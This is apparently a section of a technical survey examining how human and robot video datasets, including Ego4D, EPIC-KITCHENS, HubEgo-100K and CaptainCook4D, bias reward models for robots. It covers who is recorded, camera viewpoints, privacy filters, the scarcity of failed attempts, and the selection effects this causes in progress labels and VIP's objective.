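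Miech and colleagues checked 400 of these clips by hand and found that 51% showed at least one object or action mentioned in the text. This is a lenient test, since a clip passes if the speaker mentions a bowl and a bowl is on the counter. Han, Xie and Zisserman found in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* (2022) that only about 30% of whole sentences described something that could be matched to a moment in the video, and that about 15% were already at the right moment. These figures, like the others for HowTo100M, need checking against the papers.

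Participants in EPIC-KITCHENS also tended to describe actions slightly late. Damen and colleagues corrected this by asking four annotators to mark the start and end of each action, then combining the marks that agreed best. Doing the same for 136 million clips would be very expensive. A cheaper remedy is to let each clip match any of several neighbouring sentences during training. This helps a model learn what eggs look like, but a reward model must detect when the eggs are in the bowl, and loose matching makes that timing less precise.

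This problem is probably one reason the reward models described earlier do not use instructional video. When goals are given in words, using the raw subtitles as those goals would train the model to reward many images for goals they do not show.

### The performer's reason for acting

People at home usually open a drawer to get something from it, but Something-Something workers open one because they are paid for acceptable clips of the action named in a template. The clip can end as soon as the drawer is open. It is good evidence of what opening a drawer looks like, but it contains almost no information about when someone would want the drawer open.

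The frequency of the clips cannot supply that information either. The probability that someone will do an action in a given situation is proportional to

P(situation | action) × P(action).

In ordinary life, P(action) and P(situation | action) both reflect people's needs. In Something-Something, the website limits which templates workers can choose, partly to keep the classes balanced, so P(action) largely reflects the organisers' decisions. The dataset has 986 clips of "Holding something" and 77 of "Poking a hole into some substance", but this ratio of about 13 to 1 doesn't measure how much more often people want to hold things. P(situation | action) is also unreliable, because the worker can arrange the scene to suit the template.

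One template has workers poke a stack so that it collapses, and another has them poke a stack without making it collapse. Both kinds of clip end in success, so a label derived from time gives 1 to both the fallen stack and the standing one. Without the template's sentence, these labels don't indicate which outcome people would prefer.

The user normally supplies that sentence, or a picture of the goal, so the missing reason matters less than it might seem. If someone asks a robot to close a drawer, the reward model only has to recognise a closed drawer. The reason matters more when the request leaves something out. A contributor asked to wipe something off a table can stop once an observer would recognise wiping, whereas someone who wants to eat there stops when the table is clean. A progress model trained on the contributor's clip may score the task as complete before the table is clean.

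In *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta (2017) tried to recover intent from Charades by sorting its videos into 30 groups according to which actions occurred together. Putting on clothes, putting on shoes and opening a door, for example, might indicate that someone is leaving the house. They then tested whether a video-recognition network could predict the right group, and it succeeded 15.1% of the time. The network is old, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do. A better network still would not solve the underlying problem, which is that the groups describe what the scriptwriter had in mind. The actor may put on shoes, open the door and then sit down to upload the clip.

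People who are asked to film a task can still have their own reason for doing it. The contributors to Amirian and colleagues' HubEgo-100K, for example, film their real work without a script. A tailor who agrees to film some sewing still has to finish the garment and satisfy the customer. Organisers could do the same for household chores by asking people to record the washing-up when they have dishes to wash.

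### What staging does well

Staging is still the quickest way to collect clips of an action that people seldom film. Most of EgoDex's verbs have over 1,000 demonstrations each, whereas a few verbs account for most of EPIC-KITCHENS. Something-Something's smallest class has only 77 clips, but that is enough to show the action in many hands and rooms. The organisers also know what each clip is supposed to show before anyone films it. In Charades, where workers checked the actions afterwards, Sigurdsson and colleagues measured a label precision of 95.6%.

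An organiser can also arrange contrasts that everyday footage rarely provides. Goyal and colleagues grouped similar templates and encouraged workers to film several from a group with the same object. One worker might poke a bottle so lightly that it stays still, then hard enough to move it, then hard enough to knock it over. The hand and bottle appear in every clip, so a model has to use what happens to the bottle to tell the clips apart. For training a reward model, such clips are arguably more useful than another hour of cooking footage.

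A staged clip can still fit more than one template, since a person putting a cup on a table is also moving it down. Goyal and colleagues report that ambiguous labels made their results harder to interpret. Even when the action is known, its start and end can be unclear. When Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta asked workers to mark the actions in Charades again, the median difference from the original marks was 0.9 seconds at the start and 1.4 seconds at the end. A difference of 1.4 seconds is 11% of the average action's 12.8 seconds, but it would be nearly half of a three-second action.

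Giving a model the same number of clips for each action may not make it equally good at all of them either. The same three researchers limited every Charades class to 100 examples and retrained a recognition network. Accuracy for "standing on a chair" rose by 52.2%, while accuracy for "holding a laptop" fell by 65.8%. The laptop class resembles many others, with five sharing its object and 18 sharing its verb, so the network seems to need more examples to distinguish it. The experiment tested recognition rather than reward learning, but if the result also holds there, an organiser should spend the budget on actions that are easy to confuse, such as opening and closing the same drawer, even if the class sizes end up uneven.

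## Who is recorded, where, and through which camera

A video collection can include all the right actions but show them performed only by young adults, only in city kitchens, or only from a camera angle that misses the worktop. Organisers usually describe their cameras and filters in detail but publish much less about the people recorded, and some of the newest collections give no demographic information.

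### The people wearing the cameras

Four people in their twenties recorded the 37 hours of video in UT Ego, an early egocentric collection. *Predicting Important Objects for Egocentric Video Summarization* (2015) lists them as an undergraduate, two graduate students and an office worker. Later collections, including EPIC-KITCHENS, still relied largely on graduate students, according to Grauman and colleagues. The Ego4D teams advertised more widely, and some looked for people in particular trades, such as bakers, carpenters and mechanics.

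| Collection | People | Hours per person | Places | Published details of the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Ego | 4 | 9.3 | Not counted | Age range and occupations |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 37 | 2.7 | 45 kitchens in 4 cities | Home cities and number of nationalities, for the first 32 |
| Ego4D | 931 | 3.9 | 74 locations in 9 countries | Gender, age and occupation for 64%; ethnicity or origin at most sites |
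| Ego-Exo4D | 740 | 0.3 | 123 scenes in 13 cities | Gender and age; ethnicity at most sites; experience of the task |
| EgoVerse | 2,087 | 0.7 | 240 scenes | No demographics |
| HubEgo-100K | 12,227 | 0.8 | 15,548 pairings of a person and a type of place | No demographics |

Amirian and colleagues compiled most of these counts for their comparison of datasets. Ego-Exo4D shows skilled activities, such as cooking, bike repair and music, from a camera worn by the participant and from fixed cameras at the same time. Its figure for hours per person is based only on the 221 hours from the worn cameras.

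The number of people matters because one person's footage repeats the same habits in the same surroundings. Contributions can also be very uneven, even when many people take part. In HubEgo-100K, the median contributor recorded 21.3 minutes and the most active recorded 22.3 hours. The formula used earlier for skill groups gives an effective number of 3,385 contributors, just over a quarter of the actual number.

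The Ego4D paper reports 931 camera wearers, while the project's website and *The Ego4D Dataset*, a page by one of the collaborators, both give 923. The missing demographic data is a bigger problem than this negligible discrepancy. Demographics are known for only 64% of the participants, or about 596 people, because some teams did not collect the information and some participants declined to give it. Among those 64%, 45% are women and 96 people are over 50. Since the other participants' ages are unknown, people over 50 could make up anywhere from 10% to 46% of all wearers. The true share is probably near the bottom of that range, because several teams recruited mainly people in their twenties. In Singapore, for example, 31 of the 40 participants were in their twenties.

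Women's share of the wearers may also differ from their share of the footage. The Hyderabad team recorded about 660 hours, more than any other team, with 94 men and 44 women. The Catania team is unusual in reporting hours by gender, and women recorded 38% of its footage.

*Ego-Exo4D* (2023) reports ages from 18 to 74, with 37% of participants identifying as female and 60% as male. The gender balance varies by activity. In Tokyo, all 14 football players were men, and 13 belonged to one university's club. Participants could decline to give their ethnicity, as 43 of the 90 in Philadelphia did, and the teams in California, New York and Pittsburgh did not collect it. The dataset also includes a questionnaire on skill, which covers how often people do the task, how many years they have done it and whether they have relevant qualifications. In reward learning, a developer can use the answers to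 check whether the person whose final frame gets a progress label of 1 was competent at the task.

Damen and colleagues recruited the first 32 EPIC-KITCHENS participants in Bristol (15), Toronto (8), Catania (8) and Seattle (1). The participants were unpaid volunteers of ten nationalities, and the published description omits their ages and genders.

Researchers sometimes fill in missing demographic information by guessing. For *EgoPrivacy* (2025), a study of what egocentric video reveals about its wearer, Mechanical Turk workers judged the gender, race and age of people in Charades-Ego from three or four videos of each person. They did the same for Ego-Exo4D participants who had not volunteered the information. These labels reflect how people look to strangers, so they are a poor substitute for self-reports. Even the number of people in Charades-Ego is uncertain, since its creators reported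 112 but Damen and colleagues list 71.

Company collections disclose the least about the people recorded. EgoVerse's database identifies each demonstrator by a code and has no field for age, gender or country. HubEgo-100K contains no demographic attributes, according to its documentation. Build AI gives the average hours per worker (4.68 for Egocentric-10K and 7.06 for Egocentric-100K) but not the number of workers. Dividing the total hours by these averages suggests about 2,100 and 14,200 workers. Amirian and colleagues list no head count for EgoDex either.

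### Handedness, disability and income

The published participant summaries for these collections omit handedness, disability and income. By a commonly cited estimate, one person in ten is left-handed. If participants were a random sample of the population, the 37 people in EPIC-KITCHENS would probably include three or four left-handers, and there would be a 48% chance that the seven people whose footage trained PROGRESSOR included none (0.9⁷ = 0.48).

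Handedness may matter little when the goal is a photograph of the finished state, because an open drawer looks the same whichever hand opened it. It could matter more for a method that scores movement. A left-handed person may sweep crumbs across a table in the opposite direction, and a model trained only on right-handed sweeping might give that motion a low score.

The evidence on disability is indirect. Ego4D's team in Atlanta excluded people at high risk from COVID-19, which would have ruled out some people with chronic illnesses. Camera design can also exclude people. Several Ego4D devices were glasses, and the team in Indiana switched to a camera worn beside the ear for participants who needed prescription lenses. A wheelchair user's head camera would show a worktop from lower down than in most of the footage, but nobody can look up how many such recordings exist.

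The closest published information on income is occupation, which Ego4D reports for some participants. Apple phones recorded 95.3% of the hours in HubEgo-100K. In many countries that would suggest fairly well-off contributors, but the figure is hard to interpret because Hub Labs removed all location data.

### Nine countries, unevenly represented

Grauman and colleagues acknowledge that Ego4D's wearers generally live in cities or college towns. The Hyderabad team partly made up for this by sending cameras to coordinators in five Indian states, where participants included farmers, blacksmiths and people making bricks by hand.

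The countries contributed very different amounts of footage. By the teams' own figures, added together, sites in the United States supplied about 37% of the hours, India 18%, Saudi Arabia 12%, Italy 10%, Colombia 8% and Britain 7%. Japan, Rwanda and Singapore shared the remaining 8% or so. The effective number of countries is 4.8.

The footage from some countries also shows little of ordinary life there. All 453 hours from Saudi Arabia come from one university's compound, which has its own supermarkets, golf course and beaches, and the 66 participants came from 20 countries. By contrast, the team in Rwanda tried to record tasks as people usually do them locally, including washing clothes by hand, but only 14 of Ego4D's participants were there. A progress model trained mostly on videos of washing machines might be unable to recognise when someone has finished washing clothes in a basin. This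 effect is an inference, and a later section covers experiments on how well models transfer between places.

In HubEgo-100K, Amirian and colleagues count one environment for each contributor in each type of place, so its 15,548 "environments" are not comparable with EPIC-KITCHENS' 45 kitchens. Two mechanics sharing a garage would count as two environments, while a cleaner who recorded in ten clients' homes would count as one. The total could be higher or lower than the true number of sites. The release also doesn't show which countries the sites are in.

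### The people describing the footage

Reward models that accept goals in words also depend on who described the videos. For Ego4D, crowd workers at two sites in Africa described footage from nine countries. Two workers separately described each five-minute clip as if telling a friend on the phone everything that happened in it. The release includes both descriptions of each clip, with 3.85 million sentences in total.

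Grauman and colleagues warn that the descriptions will reflect local word choices at least subtly. Two narrators at the same site may share a regional term, so having a description from each doesn't remove this bias. The narrators were also watching strangers. Someone who doesn't recognise a kitchen gadget has to describe the hand movements, whereas its owner would say what the gadget is for.

In EPIC-KITCHENS, the camera wearers described their own actions, knowing what they had been trying to do. Of the first 32 wearers, 17 spoke English, 7 Italian, 6 Spanish, 1 Greek and 1 Chinese, and Mechanical Turk workers translated the other descriptions into English. Translation can blur distinctions between verbs, but is more likely to preserve the wearer's intention.

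The effect on rewards depends on the training method. R3M learned from Ego4D's descriptions, so the narrators' vocabulary could influence which images it treats as similar. VIP avoids this problem because it did not use the descriptions. None of these sources measures the size of the effect.

### One action through different cameras

Ego4D's teams used seven models of head-mounted camera to stop algorithms from adapting to just one. According to Grauman and colleagues, a head-mounted GoPro tilted downwards gives a detailed view of hands handling objects. Vuzix smart glasses share the viewpoint of the wearer's eyes but miss actions close to the body.

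If someone takes a jar from a high shelf, unscrews the lid at waist level and puts the jar on the table, the Vuzix would show the reach and, later, the open jar, but the unscrewing could happen below the frame. The GoPro would show the lid coming off but might miss the reach. Labels derived from time rise steadily in both videos, so a progress model trained on the Vuzix video could receive rising labels during the unscrewing without any frames that show the lid coming off.

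The camera also varied by location. All 400 hours from the mock apartments and shops in Redmond came from Vuzix glasses, while participants in India, Italy and Saudi Arabia used GoPros. If a model performs worse on the Redmond footage, the cause could be the camera, the staged rooms or both.

Camera angle matters most for skilled people, as the University of Pennsylvania's team found while filming for Ego-Exo4D. Experienced musicians often don't look at their hands, so the recording glasses missed the finger movements that distinguish a good player from a poor one. A dataset filmed only with glasses could therefore show beginners' hands more reliably than experts'. The fixed cameras didn't solve the problem because the musicians' bodies often blocked the view. The team added a downward-facing helmet camera, but violin bows sometimes hit it. Dancers would have performed much worse in a helmet,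 so the team hung a camera overhead for them.

Robots usually have yet another view. DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, uses two cameras fixed around the robot and one on its wrist. The fixed cameras resemble the four that Ego-Exo4D's teams placed around each participant. When only the robot and the drawer it is opening move, most of the change in a fixed camera's picture relates to the task. A head camera's whole picture changes whenever the wearer turns to look at something else, even if the drawer hasn't moved. A wrist camera keeps the robot's gripper in roughly the same part of the picture while the room appears to move around it.

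Edited instructional videos cut between viewpoints. One frame may show a presenter behind a counter and the next a close-up of the bowl, with no change in the food. A model trained to measure temporal distance has to learn that these very different images are moments apart. Training on such cuts may teach it to ignore viewpoint, but it may also learn to associate close-ups with a nearly finished dish, because presenters often end on one.

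Ego4D reports that third-person web footage prepares models poorly for egocentric video because the two look so different. Amirian and colleagues cite experiments by Xie and colleagues (2024) in which robot policies coped worst with changes in camera position. Policies choose movements rather than judge them, so these results are only indirect evidence about rewards. A user can sometimes avoid the problem by mounting the robot's camera at a height and angle common in the training video.

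### What HubEgo-100K's filters remove

Hub Labs runs its contributors' recordings through automatic filters before release, and Amirian and colleagues document each rule. The last column of the table is an inference about the behaviour each rule would remove if the software works as described.

| Filter | Documented rule | Behaviour likely to disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Head mounting | Remove footage when the phone is not on the contributor's head | Taking the phone off for a break or to speak to someone |
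| Named task | Keep only segments in which the contributor's hands perform the named task | Pausing, planning, watching a colleague, supervising an apprentice |
| Visible hands | Drop recordings with too few frames showing both hands, and cut long stretches without hands | Standing back to inspect the work; working one-handed |
| Children | Cut out any frame showing a child, with a 5-second margin | Looking after a child, or working around one |
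| Other people's faces | Cut out repeated sightings, and withhold a whole segment after a single sighting | Teaching, serving a customer, passing someone a tool |
| Private text | Apply the face rule to documents, screens, cards and number plates | Following a written recipe; checking a figure on a screen |
| Care tasks | Remove care that the contributor gives to another person | Feeding, washing or dressing someone |

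The filters leave footage in which hands are nearly always busy. The company estimates that people are doing the named task 96.9% of the time and that at least one hand appears in 94.7% of sampled frames. The skill group "Human interaction and handoffs" contains 0.1 of the 10,124 hours, about six minutes. "Healthcare and caregiving" has 123 hours despite the rule against care tasks. It may contain work such as cleaning equipment, or the filter may have missed some care, but the published totals don't show which.

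These rules are reasonable because children and bystanders have not agreed to appear in a public dataset, and hours of empty corridor teach a robot little about using its hands. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment by Long and colleagues (2026) in which only about a quarter of the Ego4D footage had a steady camera and visible hands. Adding that quarter to a robot policy's training data improved the policy slightly, while adding unfiltered clips made it worse. But the experiment tested a policy, and a reward model also has to score periods when waiting is useful.

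The filters can distort a time-derived label because each remaining segment becomes a separate episode. If a repair takes 20 minutes and a customer's face is visible from minute 8 to minute 12, the release would contain two episodes of about eight minutes each. Labelling each by t/T would give a progress of 1 at minute 8, when 40% of the time had passed, and 0 at minute 12, when 60% had passed. The catalogue gives each episode's position in its original recording, so a developer can correct these labels to about 0.4 and 0.6. The correction fails if the filters removed the end of the repair, because the last remaining frame would then look like the finish.

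Other effects on a learned reward are plausible but untested. For example, a robot should stop if a child reaches towards a hot pan. A progress model trained on this footage would have no example of this, and stopping would earn nothing because the task would not advance. With Yang and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar frames, the child's presence might lower the score whatever the robot did. This could encourage the robot to keep away from children, but the robot would not learn to respond to the danger.

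The rule about visible hands could also reduce the variety of people in the collection, since someone who can use only one hand might not reach the minimum share of frames showing both. The threshold affects some activities more than others. Both hands appear in 91.0% of sampled frames for peeling and shelling but only 52.2% for sweeping and vacuuming, where a long handle keeps the hands away from the dirt.

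Other collections differ in how they handle people besides the camera wearer. EPIC-KITCHENS participants had to be alone, so the footage lacks cooking with a partner or child. Ego4D's teams generally blurred the faces of people who had not agreed to appear, and left faces visible in 612 hours of video where participants consented. Blurring hides expressions but not actions such as handing someone a cup, so Ego4D is a better source for such behaviour than HubEgo-100K.

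Privacy rules can keep a task's goal out of the video. Ego-Exo4D includes people taking COVID-19 tests, but its guidelines required them to discard each test before the result was visible. A progress model could still learn the steps of the test from these videos, but its examples of a completed task would end with someone discarding the test instead of getting a readable result.

Organisers can also limit behaviour before recording begins. To give robots clear examples to copy, Punamiya and colleagues asked demonstrators for the industry part of EgoVerse to keep their hands in view, use a consistent strategy and avoid unnecessary hesitation or corrective movements. A developer can use the catalogue to adjust HubEgo-100K's labels, but cannot recover corrections that demonstrators avoided making.

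## How often failed attempts are kept

"Failure" can mean at least four things, and a reward model should score them differently. Someone making a cup of tea might break the pot and end up with no tea. They might pick up the salt, notice the mistake and take the sugar instead. They might finish the task badly, so that the tea is weak and half of it has spilled. Or they might put a teabag in a mug and abandon the task when the phone rings, before adding water. The t/T label gives the last frame of all four recordings a progress of 1, but only the recording with the corrected mistake should get that score.

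### Why ordinary footage has so few

Adults rarely fail at everyday tasks, and they fix most slips within seconds. Corrected mistakes are therefore probably the most common of the four outcomes in EPIC-KITCHENS, whose participants recorded entire kitchen visits. But if someone takes the salt by mistake and puts it back, the annotations list two successful actions and don't mark the mistake. An abandoned task also appears as a series of completed actions, with no label showing that the person never reached the goal.

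Peddi, Arya and colleagues (2023), in *CaptainCook4D*, list no error labels for EPIC-KITCHENS or Ego4D. They also claim that earlier datasets of step-by-step tasks show only correct performances. This is probably too strong, because videos without error labels may still contain errors. Some newer collections do discourage errors during recording. For example, EgoVerse's organisers asked demonstrators to avoid corrective movements.

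A crowd worker who drops the cup while filming "putting a cup on a table" will probably film it again to get paid, and has no reason to submit the failed attempt. Actions performed badly are more likely to be kept, because reviewers check whether the action matches the description, not whether the person did it well.

Presenters of instructional videos can edit out their errors. They might keep a mistake to show viewers how to fix it, but they have little reason to publish a recipe that didn't work.

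Robot recordings also contain few failed attempts, for partly different reasons. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, point out that robot failures take up time and can damage the hardware, and that teams training robots by imitation deliberately filter them out. Lost time and damage are less of an obstacle with human video, since a person who drops an egg can do so without damaging any equipment.

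### Collections that label errors

Some researchers have set out to record errors. In the table, an error is "spontaneous" if nobody asked for it, "instructed" if someone really made it on request while doing a real task, such as oversalting a soup, and "acted" if someone performed it for the camera with no larger task to complete.

| Collection | How the errors arose | Outcomes mainly shown | Amount |
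|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly101 | Spontaneous | Corrected mistakes | 15.9% of assembly actions are mistakes and 6.7% are corrections |
| HoloAssist | Spontaneous | Mistakes, often with help from another person | 166 hours, with each action marked correct or mistaken |
| Oops! | Mostly spontaneous | Failed attempts | About 20,000 clips (needs checking) |
| CaptainCook4D | Instructed, with some spontaneous | Tasks done badly | 94.5 hours; errors in about a third of the steps tested |
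| EgoPER | Instructed (needs checking) | Tasks done badly, some corrections | 28 hours of normal and erroneous cooking |
| EgoMe | Instructed | Incorrect imitations | 7,902 imitations, each marked correct or incorrect |
| Something-Something | Acted | Failed and pretended actions | More than 20 of 174 templates (needs checking) |
| ReSTEP (robot) | Spontaneous | Corrected mistakes | 263 of 3,156 episodes |

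The error totals for HoloAssist, EgoPER and EgoMe need checking against their label files.

### Spontaneous errors

For *Assembly101*, Sener, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) asked 53 adults to take toy vehicles apart and put them back together, with only a picture of the finished toy as a guide. Someone might, for example, fit the cabin before the interior and then have to remove the cabin. The published percentages of mistakes and corrections are based on about 60,000 assembly actions, but this total seems to count each action once per camera, and almost all of the 362 sequences were filmed from 12 viewpoints. Dividing by 12 leaves about 5,000 separate actions, including roughly 800 mistakes and 340 corrections. Removing one part can undo several mistakes, so the lower number of corrections doesn't mean that people left most of their mistakes uncorrected.

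Some people struggled with the assembly in early trials, so the team saved time by having participants take a completed toy apart first, which let them see how it fitted together. Participants might have made more mistakes without this step.

The labels also need work before a developer can use them. *Every Mistake Counts in Assembly* (2023) points out that "attach arm connector" doesn't specify what the connector should be attached to, so a correct and an incorrect attachment can have the same label. Researchers may also leave the mistakes out of training. *TI-PREGO* (2024) puts all the correct procedures in the training set and reserves the videos with mistakes for testing. This suits a detector that learns normal behaviour and flags everything else, but a reward model trained on the same split would have no examples of mistakes to learn from.

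HoloAssist contains videos of people wearing a headset while doing 20 kinds of task, including assembly. Its labels mark each action as correct or mistaken, but don't distinguish doing the wrong step from doing the right step badly. They also classify spoken interventions, such as corrections, so a developer can find where someone helped. This help probably changes the outcomes, since a person working alone might have failed or given up.

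Oops! takes its clips from online compilations of accidents and blunders. It is usually reported to contain 20,338 clips totalling over 50 hours, many labelled with the moment when things go wrong, but these details need checking against the original paper. Unlike most collections, it favours failures over successes, so a skateboarder who lands the jump is unlikely to appear. A developer could add these clips to cooking footage to supply failures, but a model might then learn to tell failure from success by whether the video shows a pavement or a kitchen.

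### Instructed and acted errors

CaptainCook4D has 384 recordings of eight people cooking 24 recipes in ten kitchens. Participants followed the recipe in the normal recordings. For the error recordings, they chose to follow a prepared script with missing or reordered steps, write their own script of errors, or improvise. Improvising also led to unintentional errors, because the participants had little cooking experience. One person making cucumber raita made three errors on purpose and also forgot to peel the cucumber.

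Peddi and colleagues tested several error detectors on these recordings, and the results reveal how common the errors are. A detector's precision P is the proportion of its alarms that are correct, and its recall R is the proportion of errors it catches. If its overall accuracy is A, the proportion of steps containing an error is

(1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P).

One detector's accuracy of 0.711, precision of 0.661 and recall of 0.149 imply that errors made up 31% of its test set (0.289/0.928). The same calculation gives 36% for a second test set of whole recordings. These figures mostly reflect how many errors the organisers requested, so they are weak evidence of how often people go wrong when they cook.

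EgoPER covers five cooking tasks and labels omissions, additions, modifications, slips and corrections. For *EgoMe*, Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had volunteers watch someone do an activity and then either copy it or deliberately get it wrong. Annotators marked steps as incorrect if they differed from the demonstration, so a volunteer who folded a shirt neatly by another method could still get this label.

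Something-Something contains failures because its contributors were asked to film them. Its templates include failing to put something into something because it does not fit, trying to pour something into a container but missing, and trying to bend something that cannot bend. About 20 others describe pretended actions, such as pretending to pick something up or to open something without opening it. These descriptions are based on the commonly used label list and need to be checked against the dataset's documentation.

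Like the bottle-poking clips described earlier, the pretended actions are useful because the hand moves much as it would in the real action while the object stays where it was. But a worker who deliberately pours water beside a cup has followed the template, and may show none of the surprise or hurried wiping that follows a real spill. Clips of two to six seconds also leave little time for anyone to correct a mistake, and an abandoned task would be hard to recognise without seeing more of what the person was trying to do.

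### Whether the labelled errors matter

A recorded error may not affect the result. In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), Loginova and Keller had five people rate errors from 25 randomly chosen videos in each of four collections. An error counted as consequential if, left uncorrected, it would plausibly change the outcome, prevent a later step or leave something in the wrong state. The raters judged 74% of the errors from CaptainCook4D consequential, 72% from EgoOops (a small collection of mostly staged errors in experiments and assembly), 65% from Assembly101 and 51% from EgoPER.

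The samples are small, but the EgoPER result suggests that a developer who gave every labelled error a low score would often penalise acceptable ways of doing the task. The raters also found most of the errors easy to notice, but this is weaker evidence because Loginova and Keller had shown them where the errors were.

Labels can also omit an error's effects on later steps. Loginova and Keller describe a CaptainCook4D recording in which someone greases a large bowl instead of the small dish in the recipe. The annotations mark that step as an error but describe the later steps as correct. They also refer to the small dish in those steps, although the video still shows the bowl.

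Some researchers create artificial mistakes because real ones are scarce. Only 17 of the labelled steps in Ego-Exo4D are marked as mistakes, and the mark replaces the step's description. Loginova and Keller therefore used language models and video generators to add 102 mistakes and 27 corrections to 50 of its scenarios. Guided by psychological research, they manually set the values that determine how likely the simulated person is to notice a mistake, so the ratio of corrections to mistakes is an assumption about people.

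*Mistake Attribution* (2025) uses an easier method that pairs existing videos with descriptions of the wrong action, the wrong object or both. A video of someone slicing an onion might be paired with "peel the onion". This can teach a model that the video doesn't match the request, but the video doesn't show a failed attempt to peel an onion.

### A measured comparison from robots

ReSTEP, a collection of robot recordings, has frame-by-frame labels that can be used to measure how little of the footage shows errors. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. They labelled the stages of each task and separately marked errors such as dropped objects and empty grasps.

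| Task and source | Episodes | Episodes with a mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels, expert operators | 1,953 | 18 | 0.9% |
| Bottles, expert operators | 959 | 66 | 6.9% |
| Bottles, robot acting alone with human corrections | 244 | 179 | 73.4% |

For parcel handling, the team marked 461 error frames, compared with 584,348 frames with stage labels, a ratio of 0.08%. At 30 frames per second, that is about 15 seconds of errors to 5.4 hours of stage-labeled video. Bottle scanning has 22,002 error frames and 699,433 frames with stage labels, a ratio of 3.1%.

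The two bottle collections cover the same task but were recorded differently. The share of episodes with mistakes was more than ten times as high in the one where the robot acted by itself and a person stepped in to correct it. Organisers who want more errors can therefore record less skilled performers. For human video, that might mean filming people the first time they try a recipe.

The ReSTEP dataset has many corrected mistakes, but every episode ends in success. A developer could use it to teach a progress model that progress can fall and recover, but not that a recording's final frame can deserve a low score. Human collections could have higher or lower error rates, since people are more dexterous than robots but do a much wider range of tasks.

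### Measuring failure in everyday footage

The annotations that Peddi and colleagues list for EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D are not enough to calculate an overall failure rate. None of the studies discussed here reports one either, though an estimate may exist elsewhere. Researchers could estimate the rate by sampling the original recordings, but they would need labels that action datasets usually lack.

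To measure how often failed attempts are kept, researchers would have to label whole attempts, each with a goal, a start and an end. Short clips would not be enough, because someone who fails to open a jar may come back to it ten minutes later. The researchers could choose stretches of video at random and follow every attempt that begins in them to its end. Choosing single frames at random would favour long attempts, because these contain more frames.

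For each attempt, annotators would record whether the person reached the goal, made and corrected any mistakes, did the task badly, or gave up. They would need a separate label for recordings that stop before the outcome is clear, so that a dead camera battery isn't counted as a failed attempt. They would also have to infer the goal, which should be easier in EPIC-KITCHENS because participants described their own actions.

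At least two people should label each attempt, because they may disagree about what counts as a mistake. In Loginova and Keller's study, agreement on whether an error was consequential ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 across the four collections, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement could be lower if annotators had to find the errors themselves.

The sample would also have to be large. Estimating a failure rate p to within d with 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² independent attempts. If 2% of attempts failed, a margin of half a percentage point would require about 3,000. Attempts by the same person are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

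The failure rate in the footage may differ from the rate in daily life. Suppose 10% of attempts fail, and participants keep every success but only half of their failures. For every 90 successes, the collection would have 5 failures, a rate of 5.3%. A collection from more skilled people who kept everything could have the same rate. To tell the two cases apart, organisers would have to ask participants to keep a diary of what they did while the camera was off and which recordings they deleted.

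## What a reward learned from selected video can represent

Leaving failed attempts out of a video collection changes what a model learns, even if the model fits every remaining clip perfectly. For simple training methods, a few lines of algebra give the size of this change and help identify which robot goals a reward learned from successes can express. Such a reward can express "open the drawer" quite well, but it cannot express "don't scald anyone" without information from another source.

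### What a model learns from the remaining clips

Let S = 1 for a video that enters the collection and S = 0 for one that doesn't. A progress model trained on time-derived labels looks for the function f that minimises the average squared error, E[(f(frame) − t/T)² | S = 1]. For any one image, the score with the smallest average squared error is the mean of that image's labels, so the best function is

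f(frame) = E[t/T | frame, S = 1].

This is the frame's average position in the selected videos. By the same argument, a value function trained to predict minus the time left learns −E[time left | frame, S = 1]. Both results are exact given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to give each frame its own score. A real network also has to estimate scores for frames that were not in its training data.

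The outcome of an attempt appears in neither formula. Suppose attempts that reach a certain state succeed with probability p, and the organisers keep a fraction a of the successes and b of the failures. Among the remaining clips, the success rate from that state is

P(success | state, S = 1) = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

If half the attempts succeed and the organisers keep all the successes but only 5% of the failures, the success rate appears to be about 95%. If they keep no failures, the apparent rate is 100% in every state from which anyone succeeded, so a cup at the edge of a tray has the same apparent success rate as a cup in the middle. None of the studies covered earlier measures how close everyday footage comes to this extreme.

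A developer who adds failed attempts back to the data also has to label their outcomes, because labels based only on time can make the state just before an accident look more advanced than it did without the failures. Suppose a successful carry takes four steps, so the image after the first step gets a label of 1/4. In another attempt, the person spills the drink at step two and stops filming, so the same image gets 1/2. With equal numbers of each clip, the image's score rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and the average time left falls from three steps to two.

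### VIP's objective

VIP starts from the reinforcement-learning problem of finding the behaviour that reaches a goal image soonest while staying close to what people did in the videos. Solving this directly would require a record of their actions. Ma and colleagues avoid this requirement by using Fenchel duality, a technique from convex optimisation, to rewrite the problem in terms of a value function V. The reward is 0 when the current image o is the goal and −1 otherwise. If o′ is the next image, the values are consistent when V(o) = reward + γV(o′).

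VIP does not train a separate network for V. It sets V to −d, where d is the distance between the encoded image and the encoded goal, and trains the encoder to minimise

(1 − γ) × mean d(first frame) + log mean exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o)).

The first term pulls a clip's opening frame towards the goal. The second term grows when an image is less than about one step further from the goal than the next one, so training pushes the earlier image away from the goal. This version follows the paper's pseudocode. The printed equation reverses the signs of the two distances inside the exponential, which looks like a misprint because it doesn't match the derivation.

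Ma and colleagues used a γ of 0.98, which limits the discounted distance to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. A goal 150 frames away, the longest span in their clips, has a discounted distance of 47.6, and one 1,500 frames away has 50.0. The ideal value function therefore barely distinguishes a long task from one that never ends.

The last frame of every training stretch serves as the goal, so the sampling rule alone makes every example a success at reaching some goal. If someone drops a cup, the clip becomes a successful demonstration of how to reach an image of a broken cup. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, is a sensible way to learn how scenes change, because the broken cup really was a few steps away. But the model has no record that the person wanted to drink tea and dropped the cup by accident.

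Ma and colleagues prove that the distance to the goal falls at every step of an optimal path if each action has only one possible result and some encoder reproduces the best achievable values exactly. They expect human video to behave similarly because people's movements are nearly optimal for reaching goals. That expectation is an assumption about the footage, and they acknowledge that a 50-frame snippet of Ego4D may not show a task from beginning to end.

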